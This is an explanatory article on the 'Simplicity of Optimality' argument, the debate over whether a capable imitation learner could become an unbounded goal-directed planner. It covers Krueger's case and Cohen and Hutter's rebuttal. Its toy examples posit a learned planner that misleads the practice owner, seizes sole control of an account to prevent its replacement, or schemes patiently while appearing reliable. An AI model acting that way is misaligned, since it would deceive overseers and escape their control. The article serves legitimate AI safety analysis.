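# The Simplicity of Optimality argument: would a very good imitator of humans become a goal-directed planner?

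## Imitation, prediction and simplicity priors

The Simplicity of Optimality argument is an AI safety argument that a very capable system trained to imitate people may come to pursue goals far more thoroughly than any person does, because "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would" and learning systems tend to favour simple rules. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger proposed the idea in a short 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. Cohen and Hutter (2025) named the argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* and rejected it, along with five other arguments that imitation learning could lead to human extinction.

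The question matters because imitation had seemed a comparatively safe way to build a capable system. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, describes a system that works mainly by outputting whatever best matches the behaviour of a reference human, and credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The hope was that such a system would avoid the undesirable behaviour that comes from having goals, at least where the reference human would clearly not behave that way. Krueger worries that the learning process will reintroduce goals. Assessing that worry requires looking at how an imitator learns, and especially at how it behaves in situations its examples don't cover.

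### Imitation as prediction

An imitator is a system trained to give each action the probability that a human would take it in the current situation. The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour supplies the examples. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both as policies, meaning rules that use everything that has happened so far to assign probabilities to the next action. The simplest way to train an imitator is behaviour cloning, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as ordinary supervised learning with situations as inputs and recorded actions as labels.

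Suppose a dental receptionist often gets a certain kind of appointment request. In response, she 70% of the time offers the slot that leaves the fewest gaps in the diary, 20% of the time offers the first free slot she sees, and 10% of the time asks the caller to ring back. Given such a request, a perfect imitator assigns these replies probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To act in her place, it draws one reply at random with those probabilities, so it does not always pick the best reply or the most common one.

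Training moves a system towards those numbers by means of log loss. For each recorded reply, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to that reply. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a reply that got probability 0.7 costs about half a bit and one that got 0.1 costs about 3.3 bits. In a neural network the probabilities depend on a great many adjustable numbers, the parameters, and the training algorithm keeps shifting these slightly so that the recorded actions get more probability. Averaged over many requests, the loss splits into two parts:

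average log loss = H(h) + D(h ‖ q), where D(h ‖ q) = Σ h(a|s) log [ h(a|s) / q(a|s) ]

h(a|s) is the human's probability of taking action a in situation s, q(a|s) is the imitator's, and the sum runs over the possible actions. The entropy H(h) measures how variable the human's behaviour is and does not depend on the imitator. D(h ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human to imitator, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Minimising log loss is therefore equivalent to minimising this divergence. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives this equivalence as part of the standard set-up.

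The receptionist's entropy is about 1.16 bits per request. An imitator that assigns probability 0.98 to the tidiest slot and 0.01 to each of the other replies has an average loss of about 2.01 bits. This is about 0.86 bits higher than her entropy, because three times in ten she gives one of the replies it rated at 0.01. An imitator therefore has to copy her lapses as well as her competence to get a low loss.

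The direction of the divergence also matters. The penalty is unlimited if the imitator gives zero probability to something the human does, but putting 1% of its probability on things the human never does adds less than 0.02 bits to the loss. A low average loss is therefore compatible with a small standing chance of actions that no human would take.

The situations an imitator meets in use can also differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift. Behaviour cloning measures the loss in situations that the demonstrator reached, but once the imitator is acting, its own actions affect what comes next, and one odd reply can lead to a conversation unlike any in the records. Cohen and colleagues cite an older bound for tasks that restart after T steps. If an imitator has error rate ε per action in the demonstrator's situations, its error in its own situations may be as large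 as T²ε.

### What the data leave open

A finite record of a demonstrator's behaviour does not determine what the demonstrator would do in situations outside that record. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" both fit every training run. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the two rules lead to different behaviour, and the training record gives no reason to prefer either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm must have inductive biases, which are restrictive assumptions that help in some circumstances and fail in others.

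In Bayesian terms those assumptions are a prior: a starting weight for each hypothesis, fixed before any data arrive. A simplicity prior gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. In the standard version each hypothesis is a program that outputs probabilities for the demonstrator's next action, and its starting weight is proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the description length, the number of bits in the shortest such program. One extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened:

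posterior weight ∝ 2^(−L) × P(recorded actions | hypothesis)

In logarithmic terms, the most probable hypothesis is the one with the smallest sum of description length and total log loss, both in bits. Suppose, for illustration, that "nearly always offer the tidiest slot" is 100 bits shorter than an accurate description of the receptionist. The prior then favours the shorter rule by a factor of 2^100. This 100-bit advantage shrinks by an average of 0.86 bits per request, so the accurate description becomes equally probable after about 117 requests and is increasingly favoured after that.

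All of that depends on the two hypotheses disagreeing about cases in the record. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that where the hypotheses agree, the data do not change their relative weights from those set by the prior. Suppose the practice has never had a computer failure. One program describes the receptionist accurately, and another is identical except for a clause that prescribes quite different behaviour after a computer failure. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, the second program has about a billionth of the first one's weight, whether the record contains ten requests or ten million. A Bayesian imitator therefore always gives some weight to odd behaviour in new situations, and it gives the most weight to odd behaviour that is simple to describe. Much of the dispute is about whether this weight is large enough for Krueger's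 conclusion to hold.

"Simple" here means simple in some programming language. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on online imitation, concede that the choice of language changes the relative lengths of programs and that nobody has clear criteria for choosing one. The usual reply is that program lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, since each language can run a translator for the other. Sterkenburg answers that, for a given body of data, the choice of language can still make an arbitrarily large difference. He also doubts that Solomonoff induction, the ideal method that applies a simplicity prior to computable hypotheses, vindicates Occam's razor. He attributes its reliability to the breadth of hypotheses it covers and cannot see what the preference for short ones adds.

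Real neural networks seem to have some sort of simplicity bias, though they do not apply Bayes' rule over programs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn Boolean functions (functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs). They found a built-in bias towards simple functions, strong enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex ones. Sterkenburg notes that they used a complexity measure based on a well-known compression algorithm as a substitute for the length of the shortest program, which cannot be computed in general. Boolean functions are very different from models of how people plan, so the study is decent evidence that some simplicity bias exists but poor evidence about which models of a human it would favour.

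A speed prior also penalises hypotheses for the computation they need. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse one that divides 2^(−L) by the program's running time, so doubling the running time halves the prior, as does adding one bit of length. This can make a large difference for planning, because a program that searches through every possible future may be very short but extremely slow.

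Much of the theory also assumes realisability, meaning that the learner's hypotheses include the process that generates the data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a typical guarantee. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a finite set of N candidate policies, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between imitator and demonstrator (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. The convergence theorems for Bayesian imitators need a similar condition. It is not obvious that any learner's hypotheses include a human's policy, which raises the question of how much of each guarantee still holds when they only approximate it.

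### Planners and instrumental goals

A planner is a computation that compares actions by their predicted consequences for a goal. The receptionist plans a little whenever she pictures a gap in the middle of Thursday's schedule. She considers a few slots, looks perhaps a week ahead and stops when the result is good enough. An optimal planner has no such limits on effort, time horizon or scope, and takes whatever action best serves its goal.

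Training can produce a planner that nobody programmed. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser. The definition deliberately depends on internal structure and not on behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a good design happened in its designer's head.

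Optimal planning causes more alarm than the receptionist's kind because of instrumental goals, which are things worth having for the sake of almost any other aim. If the aim is a diary without gaps, a person fills most of the slots and goes home. A planner with no limit on effort or scope can always make a full diary slightly more certain by getting more money, gaining influence over the other practices in town, or ensuring that nobody can switch it off or edit its calendar. Cohen and colleagues summarise two formal results about such goals. Turner and co-authors defined power as the ability to accomplish a randomly chosen goal, and found that optimal policies tend to seek it. Earlier work by Cohen and co-authors concluded that any behaviour which makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including humans.

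Both results concern agents that pursue a goal optimally or nearly optimally, under assumptions about what the agent can do. They have little bearing on lazy planning with a short horizon. Cohen and Hutter add that the case for seizing control is most plausible for long-term goals, whereas producing one accurate prediction is a short-term goal.

### Three senses of "agentic"

People who ask whether an imitator would be agentic may have any of three things in mind.

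People who call an imitator agentic may mean that its output resembles the behaviour of a goal-directed person. Any accurate imitator of a receptionist is agentic in this sense, because its messages fill the diary and chase late payers just as the receptionist's do. A big enough table of recorded replies would also be agentic in this sense within the range of its records, even though it does no planning.

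They may mean that the imitator contains a planning computation. To predict which slot the receptionist will offer, a network might work out how each slot would affect the week's diary. It would then contain a small planner by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues, though how well it plans is a separate question. Cohen and Hutter object that a related argument, which they attribute to Yudkowsky, conflates the somewhat lazy means-end reasoning that people do with an ideal kind that would use every available resource. Predicting the receptionist requires modelling the lazy kind.

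The claim that a very good imitator would become a goal-directed planner may also mean that the imitator would choose its predictions for their effects. Such an imitator might give a confusing reply because confused callers ring back with simpler requests, which are easier to predict. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their proposal for safe AI on the difference between predicting agents honestly and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. On their account, a predictor can forecast the effects of its own published forecasts without choosing the forecasts for those effects.

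Much of the dispute comes from moving between these meanings without justifying each step. Going from "it predicts people who pursue goals" to "it must contain a planner" requires one argument, and going from there to "it will plan on its own behalf" requires another. Krueger's case is unusual because it doesn't need the last step. An imitator's predictions become its actions, so if it wrongly models the human as an optimal planner, it will carry out the optimal plan, even though it never selected a prediction for its consequences.

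Today's leading language models begin as imitators. Developers first train a network to predict text, much of it written by people, which produces a base model. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards outputs that earn a high score, so it is no longer purely an imitator. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that includes prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning. Arguments about pure imitators therefore apply directly to base models but only partly to the assistants that most people use.

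Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. A shorter companion piece, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, leaves open whether later training also adds goals beyond producing plausible text. Bengio and colleagues suspect that imitation brings in human drives and that reinforcement learning from human feedback then makes the problem worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on evaluators. If both stages contribute, goal-directed behaviour in a finished assistant is weak evidence about what imitation does by itself.

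## Krueger's argument that optimal planning is the simpler hypothesis

Krueger's argument is about imitation alone, with no later training by reward. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* is a few hundred words long and has three steps:

1. A flexible model with a reasonable simplicity prior, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, and that process involves planning.
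2. Nobody should expect the model to learn exactly the right process.
3. The model might therefore implement an unaligned planner, meaning one that pursues something its makers don't want. Such a planner would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

The demonstrator need not be human. Krueger's worry depends on long-horizon planning arguably being a good model of whatever produces the decisions, so it would also cover a system trained on the output of route-planning software, for example. Hubinger and colleagues published their account of mesa-optimisers later in 2019. A note added to the top of Krueger's post now describes the post as an argument that imitating a planner is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimiser.

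Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, also thought it was close to the problem of "inner optimizers", another name for mesa-optimisers. When a commenter asked Krueger whether that was the idea, he answered "Yes, maybe?" His hesitation is understandable, because a typical mesa-optimiser has its own objective, which happened to score well in training, whereas the planner in Krueger's argument begins as the model's account of the demonstrator.

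### What the three steps need

The first step requires planning to be a simpler explanation of human decisions than the alternatives. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger says the core of the argument is an intuition that simplicity priors favour something like a planning process over something like a lookup table. To see why that is plausible, suppose, with invented numbers, that a table needs 3 bits for each situation it covers, while a planner with a goal takes 500 bits and gives the same answers. The planner is the shorter description once the record of human decisions covers more than about 170 different situations. Unlike the table, it also gives answers for situations outside the record.

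This works only if the model can represent planners and people really plan a good part of the time. Planners and tables are also not the only candidate hypotheses. Another commenter suggested that the shortest program to output a terabyte of human decisions might simulate the universe and point to a particular hard drive. That program would contain human planning only as part of the world it simulates, along with things like the weather. If the first step succeeds, the imitator is agentic in the sense that it contains a planning computation, but we can't yet conclude anything about how well it plans.

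The second step is hard to dispute for any practical system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), had already argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from his. Christiano, whose replies appear in the same document, agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it.

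But an inexact imitator is not necessarily dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and he said that how quickly this assurance fades as the imitation gets worse depends on the kind of error. He thought an imitation of Christiano that was exactly like him but 5 IQ points less clever would be fairly safe. If we know only that an imitation can pass for human, we have no assurance about anything in its output that a human judge can't detect. Krueger's third step therefore works only if the imitator's errors make its planning less limited than a human's.

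### Ordering gloves without a limit

In Krueger's one-sentence example, the human may plan over a bounded horizon (a limited number of time steps) or with a bounded utility function (one that limits how good any outcome can be). The AI might infer a version of the planning process without the bound.

To see what that could involve, suppose the dental receptionist also orders disposable gloves every Friday. A simple model of her planning is that she chooses the order a that maximises

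Σ E[u(xₜ) | a], summed over weeks t = 1 to H

Here xₜ is the number of boxes on the shelf in week t, u(x) is how much x boxes are worth to her, and H is the number of weeks she looks ahead. The practice uses four boxes a week and the deliveries are reliable, so a fifth box is worth nothing to her. Her utility function is u(x) = min(x, 4), and her horizon is H = 4.

The first case is a learner that leaves out the cap on utility and infers u(x) = x. Throughout the two-year record, the supplier rationed the practice to four boxes a week, and the receptionist ordered four every Friday. The hypothesis that she wants as many boxes as possible predicts the same orders as the hypothesis with the cap, because four was the most she could get. So the 104 orders don't change the two hypotheses' relative probability, which is still set by the prior. If the cap takes 7 bits to write, the version without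 it is 128 times as probable. When the ration ends, the receptionist still orders four boxes, but the imitator has about a 99% probability of ordering as many as the practice's account will cover.

That would be an expensive nuisance, but leaving out the horizon could do more damage. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each week that the owner of the practice will switch to an ordering system that leaves the shelf short of gloves. Over four weeks the chance is about 0.4%, and the receptionist sensibly ignores it. Over twenty years it is about 65%. A planner that counts all those weeks has a strong reason to prevent the switch now, for example by misleading the owner about the alternatives or getting sole control of the account. Its only final goal is still to keep gloves on the shelf, but preventing the switch has become an instrumental goal.

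Without a horizon, the weeks go on for ever, so many plans have infinite totals and the planner cannot rank them. A workable version needs something in place of the horizon, such as a discount that makes later weeks count for less, and this also takes some bits to describe.

The missing horizon is also easier to detect from the record than the missing cap. Because of the ration, no one could tell from the receptionist's orders that she wanted only four boxes. But if the record includes her emails, it shows her passing up a chance to protect the glove supply every week for two years, which is evidence that she isn't planning twenty years ahead. If the record includes only order quantities, and the imitator can output only order quantities, a long horizon gives the imitator few ways to do harm. Evidence like the emails is the basis of Cohen and Hutter's main objection, which is that human behaviour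 is full of signs that people are not optimal planners.

### Superhuman planning as the simpler hypothesis

In an online discussion after the post, Krueger explained that his concern was superhuman planning, which he presumed to be simpler than human planning under most reasonable priors. He rejected another reading of the post, in which the imitator learns how people plan before it learns what they want, and so plans in a human way for a somewhat inhuman goal.

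The comment supplies the direction that the third step lacked. Suppose that a description of a human planner has three parts: a search procedure of C bits, a goal of G bits, and B bits for all the limits on effort, horizon and scope. An optimal planner with the same goal leaves out the limits, so:

length of human planner − length of optimal planner = (C + G + B) − (C + G) = B

The prior then favours the optimal planner by a factor of 2^B. On this picture, the factor grows with the number of ways people fall short of optimal planning. With twenty such limits at 10 bits each, it would be 2^200.

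The same limits also affect behaviour, however, and each effect tends to add to the log loss of a hypothesis that omits the limit. If a limit takes 10 bits to describe and affects behaviour every day, the added loss will soon exceed the 10 bits saved by omitting it. Krueger's argument is strongest for limits that rarely or never affect the recorded decisions, such as the receptionist's cap under rationing.

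The subtraction also assumes that human planning is an optimal search with limits added. If people rely mostly on habits and rules of thumb, removing the limits may not leave an optimal planner, and B may not even be positive. Krueger gave no measure of simplicity to support his presumption.

### Krueger's doubts about the argument

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* lists three counter-arguments. One is that people may have information about the context of a decision that the model lacks, so the model may find a very different solution. If the receptionist overhears that a dentist is going on leave, she orders fewer gloves. A model given only the orders cannot reproduce her reasoning and may learn a statistical pattern instead. This weakens the claim that imitation recovers a planning process at all.

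Krueger also allows that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, as the surplus gloves would be, and that the approximation may be good enough. Finally, he suggests that designers could restrict the family of models specifically to rule out planning-like solutions. But some human decisions come from planning, so a model that cannot plan may imitate people worst on the tasks where imitating them would be most useful.

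Krueger ends by saying that he is significantly uncertain about how much the issue matters and would like to see more thought about it. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that imitators will be dangerous.

### Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction

Cohen and Hutter rewrote the argument before criticising it, and they consider Krueger's text no more thorough than their version. Theirs has four steps:

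1. "Accomplish X (optimally)" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably find at some point that the simplest description of some of the human actions it has observed is that they accomplish X optimally.
3. When it has to act in a similar context, it will pursue X in the optimal way and not in the human way.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves gaining complete control over humanity, so as to direct all available resources towards guaranteeing X.

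The opening premise generalizes Krueger's later comment and does not appear in the post. It compares the lengths of two descriptions and does not predict what any imitator will do.

The second step requires human actions to match optimal ones in some part of the record, as they do in some small, closed tasks. A cashier who always gives change in the fewest possible coins is acting optimally, and "use the fewest coins" is probably shorter than a full account of how the cashier counts. An imitator that adopts this description might compare piles of coins, which would be a small planning computation for that context, or it might equally use a memorised table of change.

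The third step, in which the description becomes behaviour, needs a new situation that is similar enough to the old ones for the imitator to apply the same rule, but different enough for the optimal action to differ from the human one. These requirements conflict. If the government issues a new coin, the fewest-coins rule covers it, but the cashier starts using the new coin as well, so the imitator's behaviour remains human. A dangerous case would need a context that looks familiar to the imitator but offers options that no cashier would take.

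The last step also needs a broader meaning of "optimal". The cashier's change is optimal among the piles of coins that could be made from the till. Taking over the world could only be optimal among all the things an agent could do to make correct change more certain. A record of perfect change is evidence only for the narrower kind of optimality. Cohen and Hutter object to switching between these two ideas of competence, as they do in Yudkowsky's argument, and the objection seems fair as applied to their four steps.

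In Krueger's original post, the learner tries to recover the process behind human decisions in general and gets it slightly wrong. This can happen even if no human action is optimal in the unlimited sense, as long as the record doesn't reveal that the learner's model is missing a bound. In the reconstruction, the description "accomplishes X optimally" fits its part of the record perfectly, and the error comes from extending it to a new case. Evidence that people rarely act optimally therefore damages the reconstruction more than the original, which could survive if the learned planner were human in most respects and lacked only a horizon.

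Cohen and Hutter discuss an idea closer to the horizon example. If two explanations of the data are only a small edit apart, a "messy" learning system might give some credence to the wrong one, or arrive at it first. They say not to attribute this idea to Krueger, but his example at least suggests it, since planners with and without a horizon are a small edit apart. They reply that an advanced learner would probably make the edit if it led to a better explanation. This reply is persuasive when the data distinguish the two explanations, but much less so when they don't.

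The disagreement is partly about which kind of learner to consider. Cohen and Hutter have in mind a highly advanced learner that imitates people well. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a commenter proposed judging an imitator by whether a second model, a discriminator, could tell it from the human. An imitator that violently seized control of an AI laboratory would be easy to tell from the human. Krueger replied that he did not think it realistic to assume imitation so good that even an idealised discriminator could not detect it. He was concerned with systems that people might build in the coming decades.

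Both versions work even if the imitator does not choose its predictions for their effects. Krueger makes a related point about "myopia", the tendency of ordinary supervised learning to improve performance only on the current input. Many people find such training reassuring because it has no built-in incentive to influence the world. He thinks this intuition is partly valid but may give false confidence, since a system trained this way might still behave as if it sought influence. In the glove example, training rewards only accurate prediction of Friday's order, and the long-term planning comes from the model's mistaken representation of the receptionist.

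### Strong, local and temporary claims

The argument could support a strong claim, a local claim or a temporary claim about the imitator, and each would need different evidence.

The strong claim is that a fully trained imitator plans optimally in everything it does. This would require the entire record of human behavior to be consistent with optimal planning, and every forgotten appointment in that record is evidence against it. Krueger's post claims less, since it expects a "good approximation" of the human process. His horizon example suggests a weaker claim, that the imitator uses one learned planner in every context, and that this planner is human in most ways but lacks one human limit.

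The four-step reconstruction leads to the local claim, that a fully trained imitator plans optimally in some contexts and behaves like a human elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter imagine a model that behaves like a human in most contexts but optimally for goals X, Y and Z in special contexts A, B and C, and they find it "curiously cumbersome" as an explanation of a whole dataset. If such a model did arise, testers would have to find the special contexts directly, because its average loss would barely reflect the problem. If those contexts made up one request in 10,000 and the imitator's predictions there added 10 bits of loss each, its average loss would rise by only 0.001 bits per request.

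The temporary claim is that the imitator is an optimal planner at some stage of training and becomes more human afterwards. Krueger moved towards this version when pressed on the strong one, suggesting that a neural network might learn to plan before it learned the limits on human planning. Good behaviour in the finished imitator would not refute this. But the half-trained model could do harm only if it were capable enough and had some way to act. Nobody carries out the model's predictions during behaviour cloning, so a dangerous stage would matter only if developers deployed a copy from that stage, or if the model could affect the world through the training process itself.

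## Cohen and Hutter's case that human data rule out the optimal planner

Before turning to Krueger, Cohen and Hutter argue that a very good imitator would be safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and if someone did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be imitating people terribly, and would be easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

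Cohen and Hutter use the argument mainly to set the burden of proof. Training an imitator is a powerful search for something indistinguishable from a human, which they consider a fundamentally safe thing to search for. They therefore think anyone who says the search could end in extinction should have to make every step of the story plausible. They also conclude that regulators should restrict long-term planning agents without putting the same burden on imitators. The preprint was online by April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the article in November 2025. The published abstract mentions only the case against the six opposing arguments, whereas the preprint's abstract also mentioned the short argument for safety.

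That argument hardly applies to imitators that are good but imperfect. An imitator with a low average loss can still occasionally act as no human would, and Krueger wasn't assuming that the systems people might build in the coming decades would be indistinguishable from humans. To answer him, Cohen and Hutter need a reason to think that an imperfect imitator wouldn't err towards optimal planning in particular. Their reason is that the record of human behaviour contains a great deal of evidence against optimal planning.

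### How ordinary phone calls count against a planner

Cohen had already made this point to Krueger in 2019, in the online discussion where Krueger said that his concern was superhuman planning. Cohen considered a fairly simple superhuman planning algorithm that, for most goals, would lead to taking over the world or something similarly drastic. For each goal g, a Bayesian imitator will consider the hypothesis that the human uses this algorithm to pursue g. These hypotheses all predict drastic behaviour, and the human data contain none, so Cohen expected the data to eliminate them immediately.

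He conceded that the imitator might give some weight for longer to the mistaken hypothesis that the human plans like a human but for a slightly different goal from the real one. He did not think this would cause a catastrophe, because the point of imitating people is to get a planner that is, like them, weak, lazy and cautious about its effects on the world.

How quickly the data eliminate a planner depends on how far ahead it starts and how often it disagrees with the human. Suppose that the optimal-planner hypothesis is 200 bits shorter than an accurate description of the dental receptionist, as it would be if she had twenty limits at 10 bits each. Then

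log₂ (odds of planner to accurate description) = 200 − Σ log₂ [ h(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where h(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the accurate description gave to what she did on occasion t, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the planner hypothesis gave to it, and the sum runs over everything in the record.

If π were exactly zero for every action except the optimal one, the first suboptimal action would rule out the planner hypothesis. A fairer test uses a planner hypothesis that allows for some mistakes. Suppose the goal is a full diary and a patient rings to cancel. The accurate description gives probability 0.96 to the receptionist simply cancelling the appointment. The planner hypothesis gives this only 0.03, because it predicts that she will usually invent a penalty to stop the patient from cancelling. The ratio is 32, so the planner hypothesis loses 5 bits each time she simply cancels an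 appointment. Forty such cancellations eliminate its 200-bit lead. After sixty, the accurate description is ahead by 100 bits, or odds of about 10^30 to 1.

If the record contains only calls from patients who want an appointment, and the two hypotheses give the same probability to every reply the receptionist might make, each ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. After a million of these calls, the planner hypothesis is still 200 bits ahead, and the imitator assigns almost all its probability to the receptionist being an optimal planner.

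The number of possible goals matters less than one might expect. If a billion planner hypotheses, one per goal, each had the same 200-bit advantage, their combined advantage would be about 230 bits. If each lost 5 bits per cancellation, six more cancellations would remove the extra 30 bits.

But they would not all lose 5 bits, since Cohen's premise was that this kind of planning has drastic results for *most* goals. Some goals make the receptionist's conduct optimal, such as keeping the diary full without lying to patients, staying past five o'clock or thinking about it very hard. An optimal planner with that goal would fit the record well. But the goal now includes the receptionist's limits, and writing them there should take roughly as many bits as writing them into the planner, so the hypothesis is no longer much simpler than the truth.

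A planner that waits is harder to rule out. Someone who planned optimally for control of the dental practice might be polite and reliable for years, because inventing penalties would get her sacked, so the absence of drastic acts is much weaker evidence against this hypothesis. But the receptionist's other behaviour also counts against it. She forgets to ring people back, spends quiet afternoons chatting, and turns down a course that would have got her promoted. A patient schemer might do a little of this as cover, but to predict which calls she forgets and which afternoons she wastes, the hypothesis would have to include most of an accurate description of her, which would make it longer than the description alone.

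So the elimination argument looks strong against a planner that acts optimally in every part of life. Krueger called it a very good argument but said he was still working out how decisive it was. He then turned to a possibility the argument doesn't address, that a neural network might pass through a dangerous stage before the data had ruled out the optimal planner.

### Two ideas of competence

Cohen and Hutter's later published reply uses the same evidence against their four-step version of Krueger's argument. They begin with a common objection to AI risk, that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to work out what we want. They think this objection fails for reinforcement learners, which might know what people want but choose their actions to get reward. An imitator is different because it is supposed to output the probability that a human would take an action. If it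 is clever enough to take over the world, it should be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning.

That makes it hard to see how an imitator could come to describe some human actions as optimal, if "optimal" means taking over the world to be sure of success. On that definition, no human has ever behaved optimally in any context. Cohen and Hutter mention people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, and the industry that makes ever smaller computer chips. These are extreme cases of human effort, yet they are easy to distinguish from world conquest. Cohen and Hutter object that Krueger's argument relies on two meanings of competence. While the imitator is learning, competence means sensible, high-quality work towards a goal, which looks close enough to what people do, but when the imitator acts, it means seizing all available resources.

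A good reply to this is that a planner can be optimal over a limited set of actions, like the cashier giving change. Every Thursday the receptionist arranges the following week's appointments for three dentists, and with only three she usually finds the arrangement with the fewest gaps. "She picks the best arrangement that the booking software allows" might describe every Thursday in the record. This description is short and involves optimal planning, and the fact that she hasn't taken over the world is not evidence against it. An imitator could well conclude that some human actions are optimal in this limited sense.

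The resulting imitator would sometimes be better than a human. If the practice merged with a chain and had forty dentists, the receptionist would settle for a decent arrangement, while the imitator would look for the perfect one. This is a failure of imitation in the direction Krueger predicted, but it is harmless because the planner searches only over arrangements of appointments.

The planner becomes dangerous only if it has a wider set of actions. If it could also send any message, it would get fuller diaries by lying to patients. But the receptionist has sent thousands of messages and almost never lied when there was a chance to, which is evidence against this planner as a model of the receptionist. Widening the planner's scope in ways that make it more dangerous also tends to create more occasions on which a human would have behaved differently. The reply therefore preserves the claim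 that imitators will find some human actions optimal, but in a sense that no longer leads to takeover.

This trade-off isn't exact, because it depends on the record showing what the person could have done but didn't. The receptionist's messages do show this. But the record of a company's negotiations with its suppliers may contain only the signed contracts, and a learner could not tell from those whether the negotiator had refrained from bluffing or had bluffed constantly. Such a record could fail to rule out a planner with somewhat too much scope, and that planner might do considerable damage without coming close to controlling humanity.

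### A human model with exceptions

Cohen and Hutter deny that an imitator would go on to act optimally in a context even if every recorded action there was optimal. A predictor has to account for the whole dataset, so they call a model of human behavior that makes exceptions for a few optimal cases cumbersome.

The obvious reply is that an exception can take few bits to specify. A language model already has to distinguish recipes from court judgments, usually from the first few words. If it recognises 1,000 kinds of document, picking out one takes only about 10 bits. "Behave like a human, except in chess games" is a fairly simple instruction, because chess games have their own notation.

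However, an exception takes more bits than those needed to recognise the context. Krueger's argument relies on the idea that leaving out human limits saves bits. An imitator that behaves like a human in most contexts already contains a description of those limits, so leaving them out in one context saves nothing. To plan optimally there, it has to keep the human model and add a planner with its own goal, which makes the total description longer than the human model alone.

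The addition can still make up for its extra length by improving predictions. Suppose a general model of people assigns probability 0.9 to a cashier handing over the fewest possible coins, a special rule for change assigns 0.99, and cashiers always do this. The special rule saves about 0.14 bits per transaction, so if it takes 100 bits to describe, it makes up for them after about 730 transactions. But the model could get the same improvement from a clause saying that people rarely make mistakes with change. This clause might take 20 bits, since a model that predicts cashiers at all must already represent the change they are trying to give. It would be 80 bits shorter than the special rule, and it would not imply that a cashier who found a cleverer way to guarantee correct change would use it.

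Exceptions are hardest to dismiss when they concern situations that have never come up. Cohen and colleagues, including Hutter, construct a hypothesis with such an exception in a proof about agents trained by reward. It matches an ordinary model of the human until some unprecedented event happens, then switches to a policy found by searching for high value on a given goal. Its description is longer than the ordinary model's by the bits needed to specify the goal, the event and one number that the search uses, plus a small constant for the code that runs the search and makes the switch. Until the event happens, the data cannot change the relative weights of the hypothesis and the ordinary model, as with the earlier clause about computer failures.

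The switching version starts with a small share of the weight and keeps it. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's account of imitation, since Cohen and colleagues think such simple, inhuman behaviour is fairly unlikely to appear when an imitator's actions are only sampled. They worry that a second system, which maximises a reward under a constraint to stay close to the imitator, would search for this behaviour and exploit it.

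The objection about cumbersome exceptions doesn't apply if every action in the dataset is optimal, because there is then no human model to make exceptions to. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but answer that people generally can't recognise which actions are optimally planned, so it is unclear how anyone could put together such a dataset.

In some closed domains, computers can find optimal solutions where people can't. Chess databases contain perfect play for every ending with seven pieces or fewer, and optimisation software can prove that a delivery route is the shortest possible. A developer could build a dataset entirely from records like these. A system trained only on chess endings would presumably learn to play them perfectly. But it would have learned to choose the best legal move, and it could take no other kind of action.

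The more realistic worry is that such records are mixed in with the rest of the data. Text from the internet includes games played by chess engines, code optimised by software, and writing by other AI systems. Humans did not produce this text, so the imitator predicts it more accurately by departing from its model of humans. For example, playing like a chess engine is the correct imitation when the text looks like an engine's game.

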